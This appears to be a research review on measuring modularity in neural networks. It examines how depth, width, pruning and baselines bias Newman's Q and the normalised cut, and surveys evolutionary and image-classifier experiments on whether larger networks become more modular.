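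The idealised network is an extreme case. If the layers have very different widths, most of the total weight can lie between two adjacent layers, so dividing the network into modules raises Q less. In the fully connected retina network, 64 of the 106 connections run from the inputs to the first hidden layer. With equal weights, putting those two layers in one module and the other three in a second gives a Q of only 0.068. Connections that skip layers would also weaken the effect.

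Untrained networks show a similar pattern on another score, the normalised cut, or n-cut. Researchers calculate it by dividing a graph into a fixed number of groups, finding the share of each group's total degree that comes from edges to other groups, and adding up the shares. Filan and colleagues used 12 groups, so their n-cut can range from 0 to 12, and lower means more modular. Among their untrained networks, small convolutional networks with three layers of nodes in the graph scored between 10.90 and 10.95, fully connected networks with six layers of nodes scored between 10.2 and 10.4, and versions of VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, scored between 8.45 and 8.63. The deepest networks therefore looked the most modular before training, but the networks also differ in width and design, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

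### Why width has the opposite effect

Even a random graph has a positive Q. Guimerà and colleagues studied graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of being connected. In one example with 200 nodes and a 2 per cent chance, each node has about four edges. A random division into seven equal groups would put about eight edges inside each group, but the best division typically puts about 36 there, which gives a Q of about 0.49. That is within the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Newman and Girvan found for networks with strong groups.

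The high score comes from searching for the best division. There are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that at least one will, by luck, have far more edges inside its groups than average. Newman's chance term doesn't correct for this, because it gives the number of edges expected inside the groups of a division chosen in advance, not of the best one found by searching.

The Q that arises by chance falls as nodes gain more edges. Reichardt and Bornholdt predicted that the Q of a sparse random graph would be about 0.97/√*d*, where *d* is the average degree. This gives 0.485 for the example with four edges per node, 0.097 at an average degree of 100, and less than 0.01 at 10,000. Guimerà and colleagues had estimated a steeper decline, with *d* to the power of −2/3. *Modularity of Erdős-Rényi random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2018) settled the exponent by proving that Q is of order 1/√*d*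 over a wide range of densities.

Similar rules hold for other kinds of random graph. *Modularity of random intersection graphs* (2025) cites one for random graphs whose nodes all have the same degree. *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* finds that when degrees vary, Q is proportional to the average of √*d* divided by the average of *d*.

In a fully connected layer no edges are missing, so chance differences come from the sizes of the weights. These should average out in much the same way. A hidden neuron in a network of width *n* has 2*n* connections, so making every layer four times as wide should roughly halve the part of Q that comes from chance. The part that comes from depth would stay the same, so an untrained network should score slightly lower as it gets wider and approach the value set by its depth.

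Chance can also raise the number of modules while Q stays low, so extra modules alone are not a sign of modularity. *Dissociable changes in functional network topology underlie early category learning* (2014) compared networks of human brain activity with randomised versions that kept every node's degree. The real networks had an average Q of 0.18 and an average of 4.32 modules, while the randomised ones had an average Q of 0.04 and an average of 7.72 modules.

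### Parameter count combines depth and width

A fully connected network with four layers of 1,024 neurons has 3,145,728 weights, the same number as one with 49 layers of 256 neurons. If all the weights are equal, so that neither network has learned anything, Q is 0.167 with two modules for the first network and 0.732 with seven modules for the second.

Q can also fall as the parameter count grows. Widening every layer from 256 to 1,024 neurons multiplies the number of weights by 16 but leaves the depth part of Q unchanged and lowers the chance part. How Q changes with parameter count therefore depends on whether the network gets deeper or wider.

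Depth alone would raise Q in the 2022 group's proposed series of increasingly deep networks, so a rise would not show whether the optimiser had produced modules. In 2009, Good and colleagues warned more generally against comparing detailed values of Q across different networks, and gave plotting Q against network size as an example. Very large graphs often have a Q close to 1. Blondel and colleagues' graph of web pages, for example, had a Q of at least 0.984. Good and colleagues thought such a high Q might show only that a graph was very different from a random one, not that it was especially modular.

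### Normalised Q

Biologists had to deal with this problem when they compared the chemical networks of different species. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, studied 117 species of bacteria, whose networks ranged from about 100 nodes to about 400. They used a normalised score:

*Q*ₘ = (*Q* − *Q*ᵣₐₙ𝒹) / (*Q*ₘₐₓ − *Q*ᵣₐₙ𝒹)

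*Q*ᵣₐₙ𝒹 is the average Q of randomised versions of the network, and *Q*ₘₐₓ is the highest Q that such a network could have. A score of 0 means the network is no more modular than its random versions, and 1 means it is as modular as possible. To calculate *Q*ᵣₐₙ𝒹, Parter and colleagues averaged Q over 100 random networks with the same node degrees as the real one. They estimated *Q*ₘₐₓ as 1 − 1/*M*, where *M* is the number of modules in the real network.

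Because of this estimate, *Q*ₘ depends on the number of modules. The Q of Good and colleagues' ring of 24 cliques differs by less than half a per cent between a division into 24 modules and one into 12. If the random versions averaged a Q of 0.45, *Q*ₘ would be 0.82 with 24 modules and 0.90 with 12, a difference of about 10 per cent.

The bacteria also show that normalising Q may not remove all the effects of size. Parter and colleagues found that species in more variable environments had more modular networks; the correlation between variability and normalised Q was 0.63. But those species also tended to have larger networks. When the researchers controlled statistically for size, the correlation fell to 0.24, although it was still 0.59 when they instead reduced all the networks to 60 nodes.

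The biggest decision is how to randomise the network. *Habitat variability does not generally promote metabolic network modularity* (2015) warns that biologically implausible random networks have led researchers to overestimate some network measures. The equivalent mistake for a neural network would be to let randomised connections run between any two layers, which would destroy the layers and leave the random versions with almost no depth effect. For the idealised network with sixteen layers of 256 neurons, *Q*ᵣₐₙ𝒹 would then be about 0.04 and *Q*ₘ about 0.72, even though the network has learned no structure.

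### Baselines that keep the layers

Filan and colleagues avoided this mistake by shuffling the weights separately within each layer. For convolutional networks, they shuffled the edge weights between channels. The shuffled networks have the same depth, widths and distribution of weights in each layer as the trained one. Shuffling doesn't change the idealised network, because all its weights are equal, so *Q*ᵣₐₙ𝒹 equals Q and *Q*ₘ is 0 at every depth.

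Shuffling still removes more than modular structure. A trained neuron may have unusually strong connections overall, perhaps because it responds to a useful part of an image, or unusually weak ones because it receives a pixel that is always black. Shuffling spreads these weights across the layer and so changes each neuron's total connection strength, whereas Newman's chance term keeps those totals fixed. A difference between a trained network and its shuffled versions could therefore partly reflect differences in neurons' total strength rather than modules.

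One could also build the layers into Q itself. Ecologists do this for graphs with two kinds of nodes, such as flowers and the insects that visit them, where edges run only between the two kinds. Leung and Weitz (2015), in *Conflicting attachment and the growth of bipartite networks*, give the formula as

*Q* = (1/*E*) Σᵢⱼ (*B*ᵢⱼ − *k*ᵢ*d*ⱼ/*E*)

where the sum covers pairs in the same module, *E* is the number of edges, *B*ᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins *i* and *j*, and *k*ᵢ and *d*ⱼ are their degrees. The chance term covers only pairs that could be connected. If researchers calculated it separately for each pair of neighbouring layers, every edge in the idealised network would have an expected weight equal to its actual weight. Any division would then score 0, whatever the depth.

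That would remove the depth effect, but not every effect of size. Dormann and Strauss (2013), in *Detecting modules in quantitative bipartite networks*, tested a weighted version of this score on 840 simulated two-layer networks with known modules. The networks had 30 by 50 or 100 by 400 nodes, three or ten modules, and varying amounts of noise. Q still depended strongly on network size, noise and the number of modules. Their search did worse on the larger networks, and they suggested running it for longer.

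### Significance is not the size of the effect

Random networks are also commonly used to calculate a z-score, which *Fast and accurate determination of modularity and its effect size* (2014) defines for Q. It is the difference between a network's Q and the average Q of random networks, divided by the standard deviation among the random networks. In *Modular co-evolution of metabolic networks*, for example, the human metabolic network has a Q of 0.8868, and fifty randomised versions averaged 0.7804. Because the standard deviation was just 0.0056, a difference of only 0.106 gives a z-score of 19.

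A z-score measures how unlikely it is that chance produced the difference. In large networks, random variations tend to average out and the standard deviation shrinks, so z can rise while the difference stays the same or falls. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, two of the trained image classifiers that Filan and colleagues tested, show how misleading this can be. They have similar designs, with 18 and 34 layers.

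| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| n-cut of the trained network | 7.90 | 6.318 |
| Average n-cut of 100 shuffled versions | 8.51 | 6.375 |
| Difference | 0.61 | 0.057 |
| Standard deviation among shuffled versions | 0.28 | 0.001 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 2.2 | 57 |

ResNet-34 looks much more modular than ResNet-18 on the raw n-cut. But its shuffled versions also have a much lower n-cut, and the difference between the real and shuffled networks is only about a tenth as large as in ResNet-18. The z-score is about 26 times as large for ResNet-34, which again makes it look more modular. Two networks can't establish a trend, but a study that reported only raw scores or only z-scores would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that reported the difference.

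The p-values don't help either. Both are 0.01, which is about the lowest possible with 100 shuffles. They show that each trained network had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions, but not how much lower.

*Robustness modularity in complex networks* (2021) recommends the difference between a network's Q and the average best Q of its randomised versions as one useful measure. This avoids both the unstable estimate of *Q*ₘₐₓ and the shrinking standard deviation. But a deep network's higher baseline leaves less room for the difference to grow. With a baseline of 0.732, as in the 49-layer example, even a perfect Q of 1 would be only 0.268 higher, whereas with a baseline of 0.167, a network with enough modules could in principle score more than 0.8 higher. Readers therefore need both the baseline and the difference.

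### Pruning changes the baseline

Researchers often prune a network before looking for modules, which makes the graph sparser. By the 1/√*d* rule, removing 90 per cent of the edges from a sparse random graph would roughly triple its Q, as long as the average degree stayed well above 1. McDiarmid and Skerman show that Q approaches 1 once the average degree falls to 1 or below, because the graph breaks into many small pieces. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* argues that locally dense groups also arise by chance more easily in sparse gene networks, so a comparison needs random networks with the same number of connections.

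Pruning can make a neural network look more modular even when it has learned nothing. Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The networks classified about 10 per cent of the images correctly, no better than guessing. Before pruning, their average n-cut was about 10.3, the same as for untrained networks. After the researchers pruned 90 per cent of the weights, it fell to about 9.3 (a lower n-cut indicates more modularity), and shuffled versions of the pruned networks scored the same.

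Shuffling all the weights, including the zeros, keeps the density fixed but moves the surviving connections. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), Filan and colleagues made 320 such shuffles of each network. They also tried shuffling only the non-zero weights, which leaves every surviving connection in place. In networks trained on real images, these versions were more modular than the fully shuffled ones but less modular than the trained networks. So both which connections survived and their weights contributed to the trained networks' modularity, and the measured effect of learning depends on the baseline.

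A shuffled network also can't show whether the training procedure tends to produce modules regardless of the task. Simulated evolution can have this tendency. In *Evolution of Networks for Body Plan Patterning*, random networks had a Q of about 0.29, but networks that mutated and reproduced without selection for any function reached about 0.45. Training on random labels is a similar test for gradient descent. Filan and colleagues extended this training from 20 passes through the data to 1,000, and the n-cut before pruning was still at the untrained level, so gradient descent alone did not produce modules, at least in those networks.

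### What a fair comparison has to report

A fair test would train two series of networks on the same task, one increasing in width and the other in depth. In the wider series, Q should stay level or fall slightly if nothing modular is learned, so a rise would be fairly strong evidence for the hypothesis. In the deeper series, only a rise above the baseline would count as evidence. The study should report each network's width, depth and parameter count and, if it prunes the networks, the share of connections left.

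For each size, a study should report the raw Q and the number of modules for the trained networks, for versions shuffled within each layer, and for untrained networks of the same shape. It should also report the difference from the baseline, with any z-score beside it. If it reports *Q*ₘ, it should explain how it estimated *Q*ₘₐₓ. It should use the same γ throughout, then check whether the conclusion changes at other values.

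The search should be equally thorough for trained and shuffled networks. Keeping the best of 100 Louvain runs on the trained network but running Louvain only once on each shuffled version will make the difference in Q look too large. Larger networks may need more runs than small ones before Q stops improving.

Finally, the study needs several independently trained networks of each size, because a difference in Q between two sizes means little unless it is larger than the variation among networks of the same size trained from different random starts. The standard deviation among shuffled versions of one network shows only how much Q varies when that network's weights are randomly rearranged, so it can't be used to estimate the variation between training runs.

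## What do very small networks show?

Few experiments on very small networks meet this standard. Most of the researchers wanted to know why living things are modular, and they kept network size fixed. Their results are still the main source of the belief that small networks are not modular. John Wentworth's post *Evolution of Modularity* called systems designed by genetic algorithms "decidedly not modular". The experiments mostly support this, but the few that varied size give little reason to think that small size is the cause.

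### Changing the goal

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) used genetic algorithms to evolve logic circuits and small neural networks. The circuits, described in the 2008 follow-up *Facilitated Variation*, consist of NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. A string of bits records how the gates connect. A circuit's fitness is the share of possible inputs for which its output is correct. One goal applies XOR, which checks whether two inputs differ, to each of two pairs of inputs, then uses OR to check whether at least one pair differs. An engineer would probably build a separate block for each XOR, but evolution towards a fixed goal produced circuits without such blocks.

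The neural networks had to recognise patterns on the eight-pixel retina that Clune and colleagues later adopted. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) describes a version in which each half of the retina can show 16 patterns, eight of which count as an object. So 64 of the 256 possible images have an object on both sides, and a network that always answered "no" would be right 75 per cent of the time.

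Kashtan and Alon's networks were not modular when the goal was always to detect an object on both the left and the right. Kashtan and Alon then switched the goal every few generations between "left and right" and "left or right", and the networks developed one module for each half of the retina and a small final part that combined the modules' outputs. Only the final part had to change when the goal did. Biologists call this condition modularly varying goals, because the overall problem changes while its subproblems stay the same.

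*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009) explains why networks that evolve under a fixed goal become non-modular. Non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better. Even a simulation that starts with a modular network soon moves to non-modular ones, because there are so many possible connections between modules that evolution almost always finds one that improves performance. Two modules of ten neurons have 100 possible connections between them, but two modules of 100 neurons have 10,000. Larger networks therefore have many more ways to lose their modularity, which is a problem for the hypothesis that modularity increases with size.

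#### The attempted replication

The 2022 group tried to reproduce the retina result and failed. Its networks were non-modular whether or not the goal varied, and changing the mutation rate, population size or selection method made no difference. However, the group did not try the logic circuits, and it used a simpler selection rule than Kashtan and Alon did. It argued that an effect as general as Kashtan and Alon had suggested should not depend on such details.

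The group had two possible explanations. Its search may have been unable to find modular solutions. Alternatively, repeating the same switch many times may favour networks that need very few changes for that particular switch, even if they are not modular. A modular network would then have the advantage only when the change was unfamiliar. To test the second explanation, the group proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set with the same subproblems and never using a goal twice.

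Other work suggests that the effect is real but fragile. Clune and colleagues did get modular networks by varying the goal on the same retina task, though the effect was weaker when the goal changed too slowly. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail to appear in other types of network.

### Making connections costly

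Clune and colleagues' main experiment kept the goal fixed and tested the effect of penalising connections. In half of the runs, selection depended only on performance. In the other half, it also favoured networks with a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. The program positioned the neurons to minimise this sum before calculating it. Connection cost was less important than performance and affected selection only 25 per cent of the time.

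After 25,000 generations, the median Q of the best networks, over 50 runs per condition, was 0.18 with selection for performance alone and 0.42 with the connection cost. The second figure has a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, from 0.25 to 0.45, because the connection cost did not always produce clear modules. The best division of the network into two modules separated the left and right inputs in 56 per cent of the runs with the connection cost and in none of the runs without it.

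Some of this rise in Q could come from sparsity alone. The networks evolved with a connection cost had fewer connections, and Clune and colleagues found that even randomly generated networks tended to be more modular when their connection costs were low. The cost also raised Q, though by less, on a task that does not divide into left and right. The stronger evidence is that in 39 per cent of the runs with a cost, the network contained one neuron that perfectly answered the left half of the problem and another that perfectly answered the right half, which never happened without the cost.

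The connection cost also improved performance and helped networks adapt faster to a new goal. The median network evolved with the cost classified all 256 images correctly, while the median network evolved without it got about five wrong. When the goal changed from "left and right" to "left or right", perfect networks evolved with the cost needed a median of 3 generations to become perfect again, compared with 65 for those evolved without it.

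Selection for performance alone did not find these better networks. To see why, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity, and found networks that performed perfectly at both high and low modularity. A non-modular network that already performs well therefore gains nothing from becoming modular unless something else, such as a connection cost, favors modularity.

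These results suggest that small size alone does not keep a network from being modular. Both groups had the same task, the same genetic algorithm and the same limit of 129 parameters, but only one group became modular.

In *Modularity and sparsity*, Livingston, Bernatskiy and colleagues (2016) evolved controllers for ten small physical robots that swam towards a light. Each controller had ten neurons and up to 60 connections. Average fitness doubled over ten generations, but neither Q nor sparsity followed the same trend. Selection favoured sparse connections to the motors, and affected modularity only because sparser networks tended to have a higher Q.

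### Experiments that varied size

*Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems* (Bullinaria, 2006) covered the widest range of sizes. Each input was one of nine small patterns in one of nine positions on a five-by-five grid, and the network had to identify both the pattern (the "what" task) and its position (the "where" task). Simulated evolution set how many hidden neurons served only the "what" task, only the "where" task, or both. Each network then learned its weights by gradient descent, and the fittest were those that learned all 81 images in the fewest passes.

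Bullinaria repeated this with between 9 and 1,000 hidden neurons. Assuming one output for each pattern and each position, these networks had 414 to about 44,000 parameters. At every size, evolution led to networks in which all the hidden neurons served both tasks. Sharing every neuron gave each task more computing power, which mattered more than the reduced interference that separate modules would have provided.

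The result also depended on connectivity and the tasks. With 72 hidden neurons, allowing a smaller fraction of the possible connections reduced the number of shared neurons almost in proportion, to practically zero at half of full connectivity or less. On another pair of tasks, modules evolved even with full connectivity. So Bullinaria could produce modules by changing the tasks or restricting the connections, but not by making the network larger.

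The loss function also affected modularity. Earlier simulations of the what-and-where task had favoured modules when networks were trained with squared error, but not with cross-entropy, which penalises a network for giving the right answer a low probability. With squared error, a neuron whose output is completely wrong gets almost no signal to change, so damage from interference is hard to repair. Cross-entropy avoids this problem, and when Bullinaria evolved the mixture of the two, the result was almost pure cross-entropy. Image classifiers and language models normally use cross-entropy as well, so they usually lack one of the causes of modularity in small networks.

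#### Are modular networks better when they are large?

Tosh and McNally (2015), in *The relative efficiency of modular and non-modular networks of different size*, gave their networks separate streams of input, which Bullinaria's did not have. Each module had eight inputs of its own and four hidden neurons, and a single output neuron combined the results. A small network had two modules and 25 neurons, including inputs, and a large one had twelve modules and 145 neurons.

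Tosh and McNally compared these modular networks with two alternatives. One had every input connected to every hidden neuron, and the other had about as many connections as the modular network, but in random places. A genetic algorithm adjusted the weights while the wiring stayed fixed. In the basic task, the network had to respond to 100 of 256 random patterns and ignore the rest. They ran each comparison 20 times and repeated it with three changes to the set-up.

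| Set-up | Small modular network, compared with fully connected | Large modular network, compared with fully connected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task | Worse | No clear difference |
| Respond to dim inputs and ignore bright ones | No clear difference | Better |
| Basic task with a stricter threshold for responding | Worse | No clear difference |
| Basic task with less sensitive neurons | Worse | Worse, by a wider margin |

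The table gives the results at the end of training. In three of the four set-ups, modular networks did better relative to fully connected ones when the networks were large. But they finished ahead in only one, although they also led early in training on the basic task. With less sensitive neurons, the trend with size reversed.

The initial weights, which were random numbers between −3 and 3, may explain the reversal, although Tosh and McNally did not test this. A hidden neuron in the large fully connected network has 96 inputs, about half of which are on at any time, so its total input is typically about 12 above or below zero. At that level the neuron is almost completely on or off, and small changes to its weights have little effect. A neuron in a module has only eight inputs and a typical total of about 3.5 above or below zero. Making the neurons ten times less sensitive would remove the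 problem for the fully connected network, and it won by the largest margin in that set-up. If this explanation is right, much of the advantage of large modular networks came from badly scaled initial weights, which designers of modern networks avoid by giving neurons with more inputs smaller initial weights.

Comparing modular networks with randomly wired sparse ones is a better test of the effect of modules, because both have about the same number of connections. At the end of training, large modular networks did slightly better than sparse ones in three of the four set-ups, but Tosh and McNally stress that the effect was weak. They also ran the basic task five times at each of seven sizes, up to 217 neurons. Modular networks did much better than equally sparse ones at small to intermediate sizes, but the difference shrank in the largest networks.

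Size in this study also differs from parameter count. The large modular and fully connected networks both have 145 neurons, but the modular one has 481 parameters and the fully connected one has 4,705. The larger networks received more information too, because each extra module added eight inputs describing the same pattern. A change in performance could therefore come from the number of neurons, the number of parameters or the extra inputs.

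### Can the optimiser find the modules?

Tosh and McNally built the modules in, so they tested only how well a modular network performs. Bushnaq's hypothesis is about whether training produces modules by itself, and an optimiser might not find modular networks even if they were clearly better when large.

Tosh tested this in 2016 by letting the connections evolve, starting from the large fully connected network. In each generation, every connection between the inputs and the hidden neurons had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching on or off, while the weights kept evolving as before. After 10,000 generations, the networks were no more modular than versions that kept each input's number of connections but randomised where they went.

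Tosh then tried a smaller network, a larger one, a different task, slower changes to the weights and faster changes to the connections. Some runs began with no connections between the inputs and the hidden neurons. Others alternated between changing the wiring and training the weights. None of these variations produced modular networks.

In most of the variations with large networks, the evolved networks also performed worse than fixed networks of the same size, so the search had missed better solutions. Tosh concluded that it had become stuck in local attractors, solutions that small changes could not improve. In Bullinaria's simulations, by contrast, evolution produced tangled networks because they learned faster. Further runs that forced the networks to be either modular or non-modular confirmed this.

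Mutation also worked against modules in Tosh's main experiment. If connections switch on and off at the same rate and selection has no effect, about half of them will end up on. The evolved networks had an average of 2,306 out of 4,608 connections, almost exactly half. A perfectly modular network has 384. If evolution had started from one, mutation would have added about four connections between modules in every generation, and selection would have had to remove them just as fast to keep the network modular. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Tosh also ran a variant in which lost connections never came back, and those networks were less modular than their randomised versions.

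The experiment is relevant to the hypothesis that optimisers produce modules because they can't handle all the interactions in a large network. Tosh's starting network has 4,705 parameters, which form about 11 million pairs. The genetic algorithm had trouble finding a good solution, as the hypothesis predicts, but it did not separate the network into modules.

Tosh did find one way for evolution to build large modular networks. The simulation first trained a single module, then copied it with all its weights and gave the copy new inputs. Repeating this produced networks of up to 16 modules. Performance fell after each doubling but generally recovered to a higher level than before. Recovery took longer in larger networks. Genes sometimes duplicate in nature, so this may be a plausible route for organisms. Ordinary gradient descent has no equivalent step, because the designer fixes the number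 of neurons before training starts.

#### When Q rises anyway

In one kind of simulated evolution, Q does rise without any reward for modules. Munn and Gallagher (2022), in *Modularity in NEAT Reinforcement Learning Networks*, used NEAT, a genetic algorithm that changes both a network's weights and structure and can make it more complex over time. They evolved controllers for a two-legged walker, a lunar lander and a swinging pendulum, with 20 runs for each. In all three tasks, the Q of the best networks rose over the generations. For the walker and the pendulum, it kept rising after performance levelled off.

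Munn and Gallagher suggest that NEAT may favour complexity and that modularity helps manage it, which would fit the size hypothesis. But they plotted Q against generations instead of network size, and did not compare it with the Q of random networks of the same shape. Q could have risen because the networks' size or density changed, even if they had learned nothing modular.

They also tried rewarding modularity directly, by increasing a walker's fitness score by up to 20 per cent if its network had a high Q. The networks became more modular, but the walkers did not walk significantly better. In a separate search for good walkers at every level of modularity, the best had networks with a Q between 0.25 and 0.5. Reasonably good walkers existed at every level, so, as with the retina, a network could perform well without being especially modular.

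### Do the modules have separate jobs?

The networks that Clune and colleagues evolved with a connection cost often had specialised modules at a Q of about 0.42. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, networks with a Q of 0.35 could show little specialisation. The networks are too different to compare these scores directly, but how the modules arose may also matter. Béna and Goodman fixed the wiring first and then trained the network to use it. In Clune and colleagues' retina experiment, the wiring and the function evolved together, so a division that didn't suit the task could disappear. Béna and Goodman's networks also specialised more readily when they had few neurons, so specialisation may weaken as a network grows unless the task grows too.

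Much larger networks trained by gradient descent can also have structural modules without specialised functions. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) studied image classifiers with hidden layers of 512 neurons. They report that an earlier method, which pushes the weights into preset groups, lowered accuracy and did not give the groups distinct roles. Their own method leaves the weights free and makes groups of neurons compete, so that only the most active group stays on for each image. An extra term in the loss encourages the network to use all the groups about equally. With this method, related classes, such as different breeds of dog, activated the same group about three times as often as chance would predict, and accuracy stayed within roughly one percentage point of an ordinary network's. A weight graph might not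 reveal these specialised groups.

### How far do these results apply to modern training?

The small-network experiments count against the simplest version of the hypothesis that modularity increases with size. Small networks became modular when connections were penalized, while larger evolved networks did not become modular without that penalty. But even Bullinaria's largest network is tiny by modern standards, and modern training differs in several ways that could affect modularity.

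The most obvious difference is the optimiser. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* shows that a small change to a genetic algorithm can determine whether modules form. If each mutation multiplies a connection's strength by a random number, a connection close to zero tends to stay there, and modular goals produce modular networks. If each mutation adds a random number, weak connections soon grow again and no modules form. Clune and colleagues changed weights by adding or subtracting a step, and Tosh added random numbers. Some small networks may therefore have failed to become modular because of the type of mutation the researchers chose. Gradient descent also adds a number to each weight, but in a direction that lowers the loss, so neither kind of random mutation models it well.

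Bullinaria's networks learned by gradient descent, but an evolutionary algorithm set which hidden neurons connected to which outputs. The experiment shows which wiring lets a network learn fastest, but it doesn't show whether gradient descent would make a fully connected network modular by weakening some of its weights.

Modern networks, unlike the retina networks, are also rarely penalised for each connection they have. Many training methods penalise large weights, which weakens connections but seldom removes them. Size could still affect modularity indirectly. If each connection contributes less to performance as a network grows, a fixed penalty per connection would remove a larger share of them, and the network might become more modular. None of these experiments tested this. It would also differ from the mechanism Bushnaq proposed, because the pressure towards modularity would come from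 the penalty, not from the difficulty of optimising connections together.

Tosh and McNally barely address the group's question about the number of modules, because they set that number themselves, at one module for every eight inputs. They mention bacterial metabolic networks, in which the number of modules rises with network size and levels off at intermediate sizes. But the division of a plain ring with the highest Q also has more modules when the ring is longer, so the rise in bacteria could partly come from the way Q works.

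## What do image classifiers of increasing size show?

Filan and colleagues had already done something close to the 2022 group's proposed experiment. In 2020 and 2021, they measured the modularity of image classifiers with between about 400,000 and 144 million parameters. Even the smallest has about 3,000 times as many parameters as the retina network. They wanted to know whether trained networks are modular at all, not whether size affects modularity, so the networks differ in task, architecture and training method as well as size.

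### The normalised cut

Filan and colleagues used the normalised cut, or n-cut, instead of Q. As a formula, this score, which is lower for more modular networks, is

n-cut = Σᵢ *W*(*X*ᵢ) / vol(*X*ᵢ)

where *X*ᵢ is one of the groups, *W*(*X*ᵢ) is the total weight of the edges that leave it, and vol(*X*ᵢ) is the total degree of its nodes. In the graph of two triangles, each triangle has a total degree of 7 and one edge leading out, so the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.286.

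If all *k* groups have the same total degree, n-cut converts directly into Q:

*Q* = 1 − (n-cut + 1)/*k*

For the triangles this gives 0.357, as before. With 12 equal groups, an n-cut of 11 corresponds to a Q of 0, and an n-cut of 8 to a Q of 0.25. Real groups are rarely equal, so the conversion is only a rough guide.

Filan and colleagues fixed the number of groups at 12 in their main experiments, so their n-cut results can't show whether larger networks have more modules. The n-cut can also make a useless division look modular. If eleven groups are tiny and almost disconnected from the rest, and the twelfth contains nearly everything else, the n-cut and Q are both close to 0, which means perfect modularity by the n-cut but none by Q. This happened in some networks trained with a penalty on squared weights, and Filan and colleagues retrained them until it stopped.

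Finding the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, so they approximated it with spectral clustering. The program calculates 12 eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, uses them to give each neuron 12 coordinates, and groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

### From 400,000 to 15 million parameters

The first design was a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 400,000 parameters, trained on either MNIST digits or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. The second was a convolutional network with three layers of 64 channels, trained on the same images. It had about 280,000 to 480,000 parameters, depending on how it handled the edges of the image, so it was not clearly larger than the first. The third was a version of VGG-16 with about 15 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

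For each design, Filan and colleagues trained five networks in each of several ways. They measured the n-cut after ordinary training, then trained further while removing the smallest weights until 90 per cent were gone, and measured it again. They compared each network with 50 versions of it with the weights shuffled within each layer. The table gives average n-cuts, with the average for the shuffled versions in brackets.

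| | Fully connected, MNIST | Small convolutional, MNIST | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.2 to 10.4 | 10.90 to 10.95 | 8.45 to 8.63 |
| Trained | 10.02 (10.17) | 10.69 (10.67) | 8.19 (3.82) |
| Trained with dropout | 9.97 (10.30) | 10.69 (10.70) | 8.84 (8.28) |
| Pruned | 8.88 (9.18) | 10.46 (10.03) | 8.13 (3.60) |
| Pruned, with dropout | 8.35 (9.25) | 10.27 (10.07) | 6.34 (7.98) |

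The fully connected networks give the most consistent evidence of modularity. In all four conditions and on both image sets, every trained network had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled versions. But the difference was small without pruning, and most of the drop in n-cut after pruning came from sparsity. Pruning lowered the n-cut of networks trained without dropout by 1.14, and that of their shuffled versions by 0.98.

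Dropout roughly tripled the gap between the pruned networks and their shuffled versions, from 0.30 to 0.90. Lange and colleagues later found that dropout makes neurons nearly identical, which may explain part of this increase. The networks were still far from cleanly divided. If you pick a group at random and follow one of its connections, chosen in proportion to weight, the chance of leaving the group is the n-cut divided by 12, or about 70 per cent.

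The small convolutional networks did not follow the same pattern. Before pruning, most had almost the same n-cuts as their shuffled versions. After pruning, they were less modular than their shuffled versions, with or without dropout. Networks trained with a penalty on squared weights were more modular than their shuffled versions before pruning, with an n-cut of 8.05 against 10.25, but less modular after pruning, with 10.75 against 9.76.

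VGG-16 gave the most extreme results in both directions. Without dropout, its shuffled versions had less than half the n-cut of the trained networks, which means they were more modular. This may be because a few weights were much larger than the rest. Shuffling scatters these weights, and each can link two channels into a small, nearly separate group. In the trained network, the large weights may share channels, so no such groups form. With dropout and pruning, all five trained networks were more modular than every shuffled version, by an average of 1.64.

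Filan and colleagues conclude that the unpruned VGG networks were no more modular than at initialisation, but their averages varied with the training method. Networks trained with dropout scored slightly worse than untrained ones, and those trained without it scored slightly better. Networks trained with a penalty on the absolute size of weights scored much better, with an average n-cut of 5.29 (lower means more modular). However, shuffled versions of these networks averaged 2.07, so their low n-cut isn't evidence of learned modules.

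The table shows no consistent relationship between size and modularity. In the bottom row, the gap is 0.90 for the fully connected network and 1.64 for VGG-16, which suggests that modularity increases with size. The row above suggests the opposite, and the small convolutional networks fit neither pattern.

#### The same size with a different task

Changing the images can matter as much as changing the network. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* trained the same fully connected design on shrunken greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. It used four groups instead of 12 and compared each network with 320 shuffled versions.

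Without dropout, all ten CIFAR-10 networks were less modular than all their shuffled versions before pruning. After pruning, five of the ten still were, and only one was more modular than all its shuffled versions. On Fashion-MNIST, all ten pruned networks were more modular than all their shuffled versions, though they had the same number of parameters as the CIFAR-10 networks. Dropout again made a large difference, with nine of the ten pruned CIFAR-10 networks more modular than all their shuffled versions.

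Using two groups instead of four reversed the result. With two groups, nine of the ten pruned CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were more modular than all of their shuffled versions, but none of the MNIST or Fashion-MNIST networks were. A search for the highest Q would have chosen the number of groups for each network, although the resolution limit might have affected that choice.

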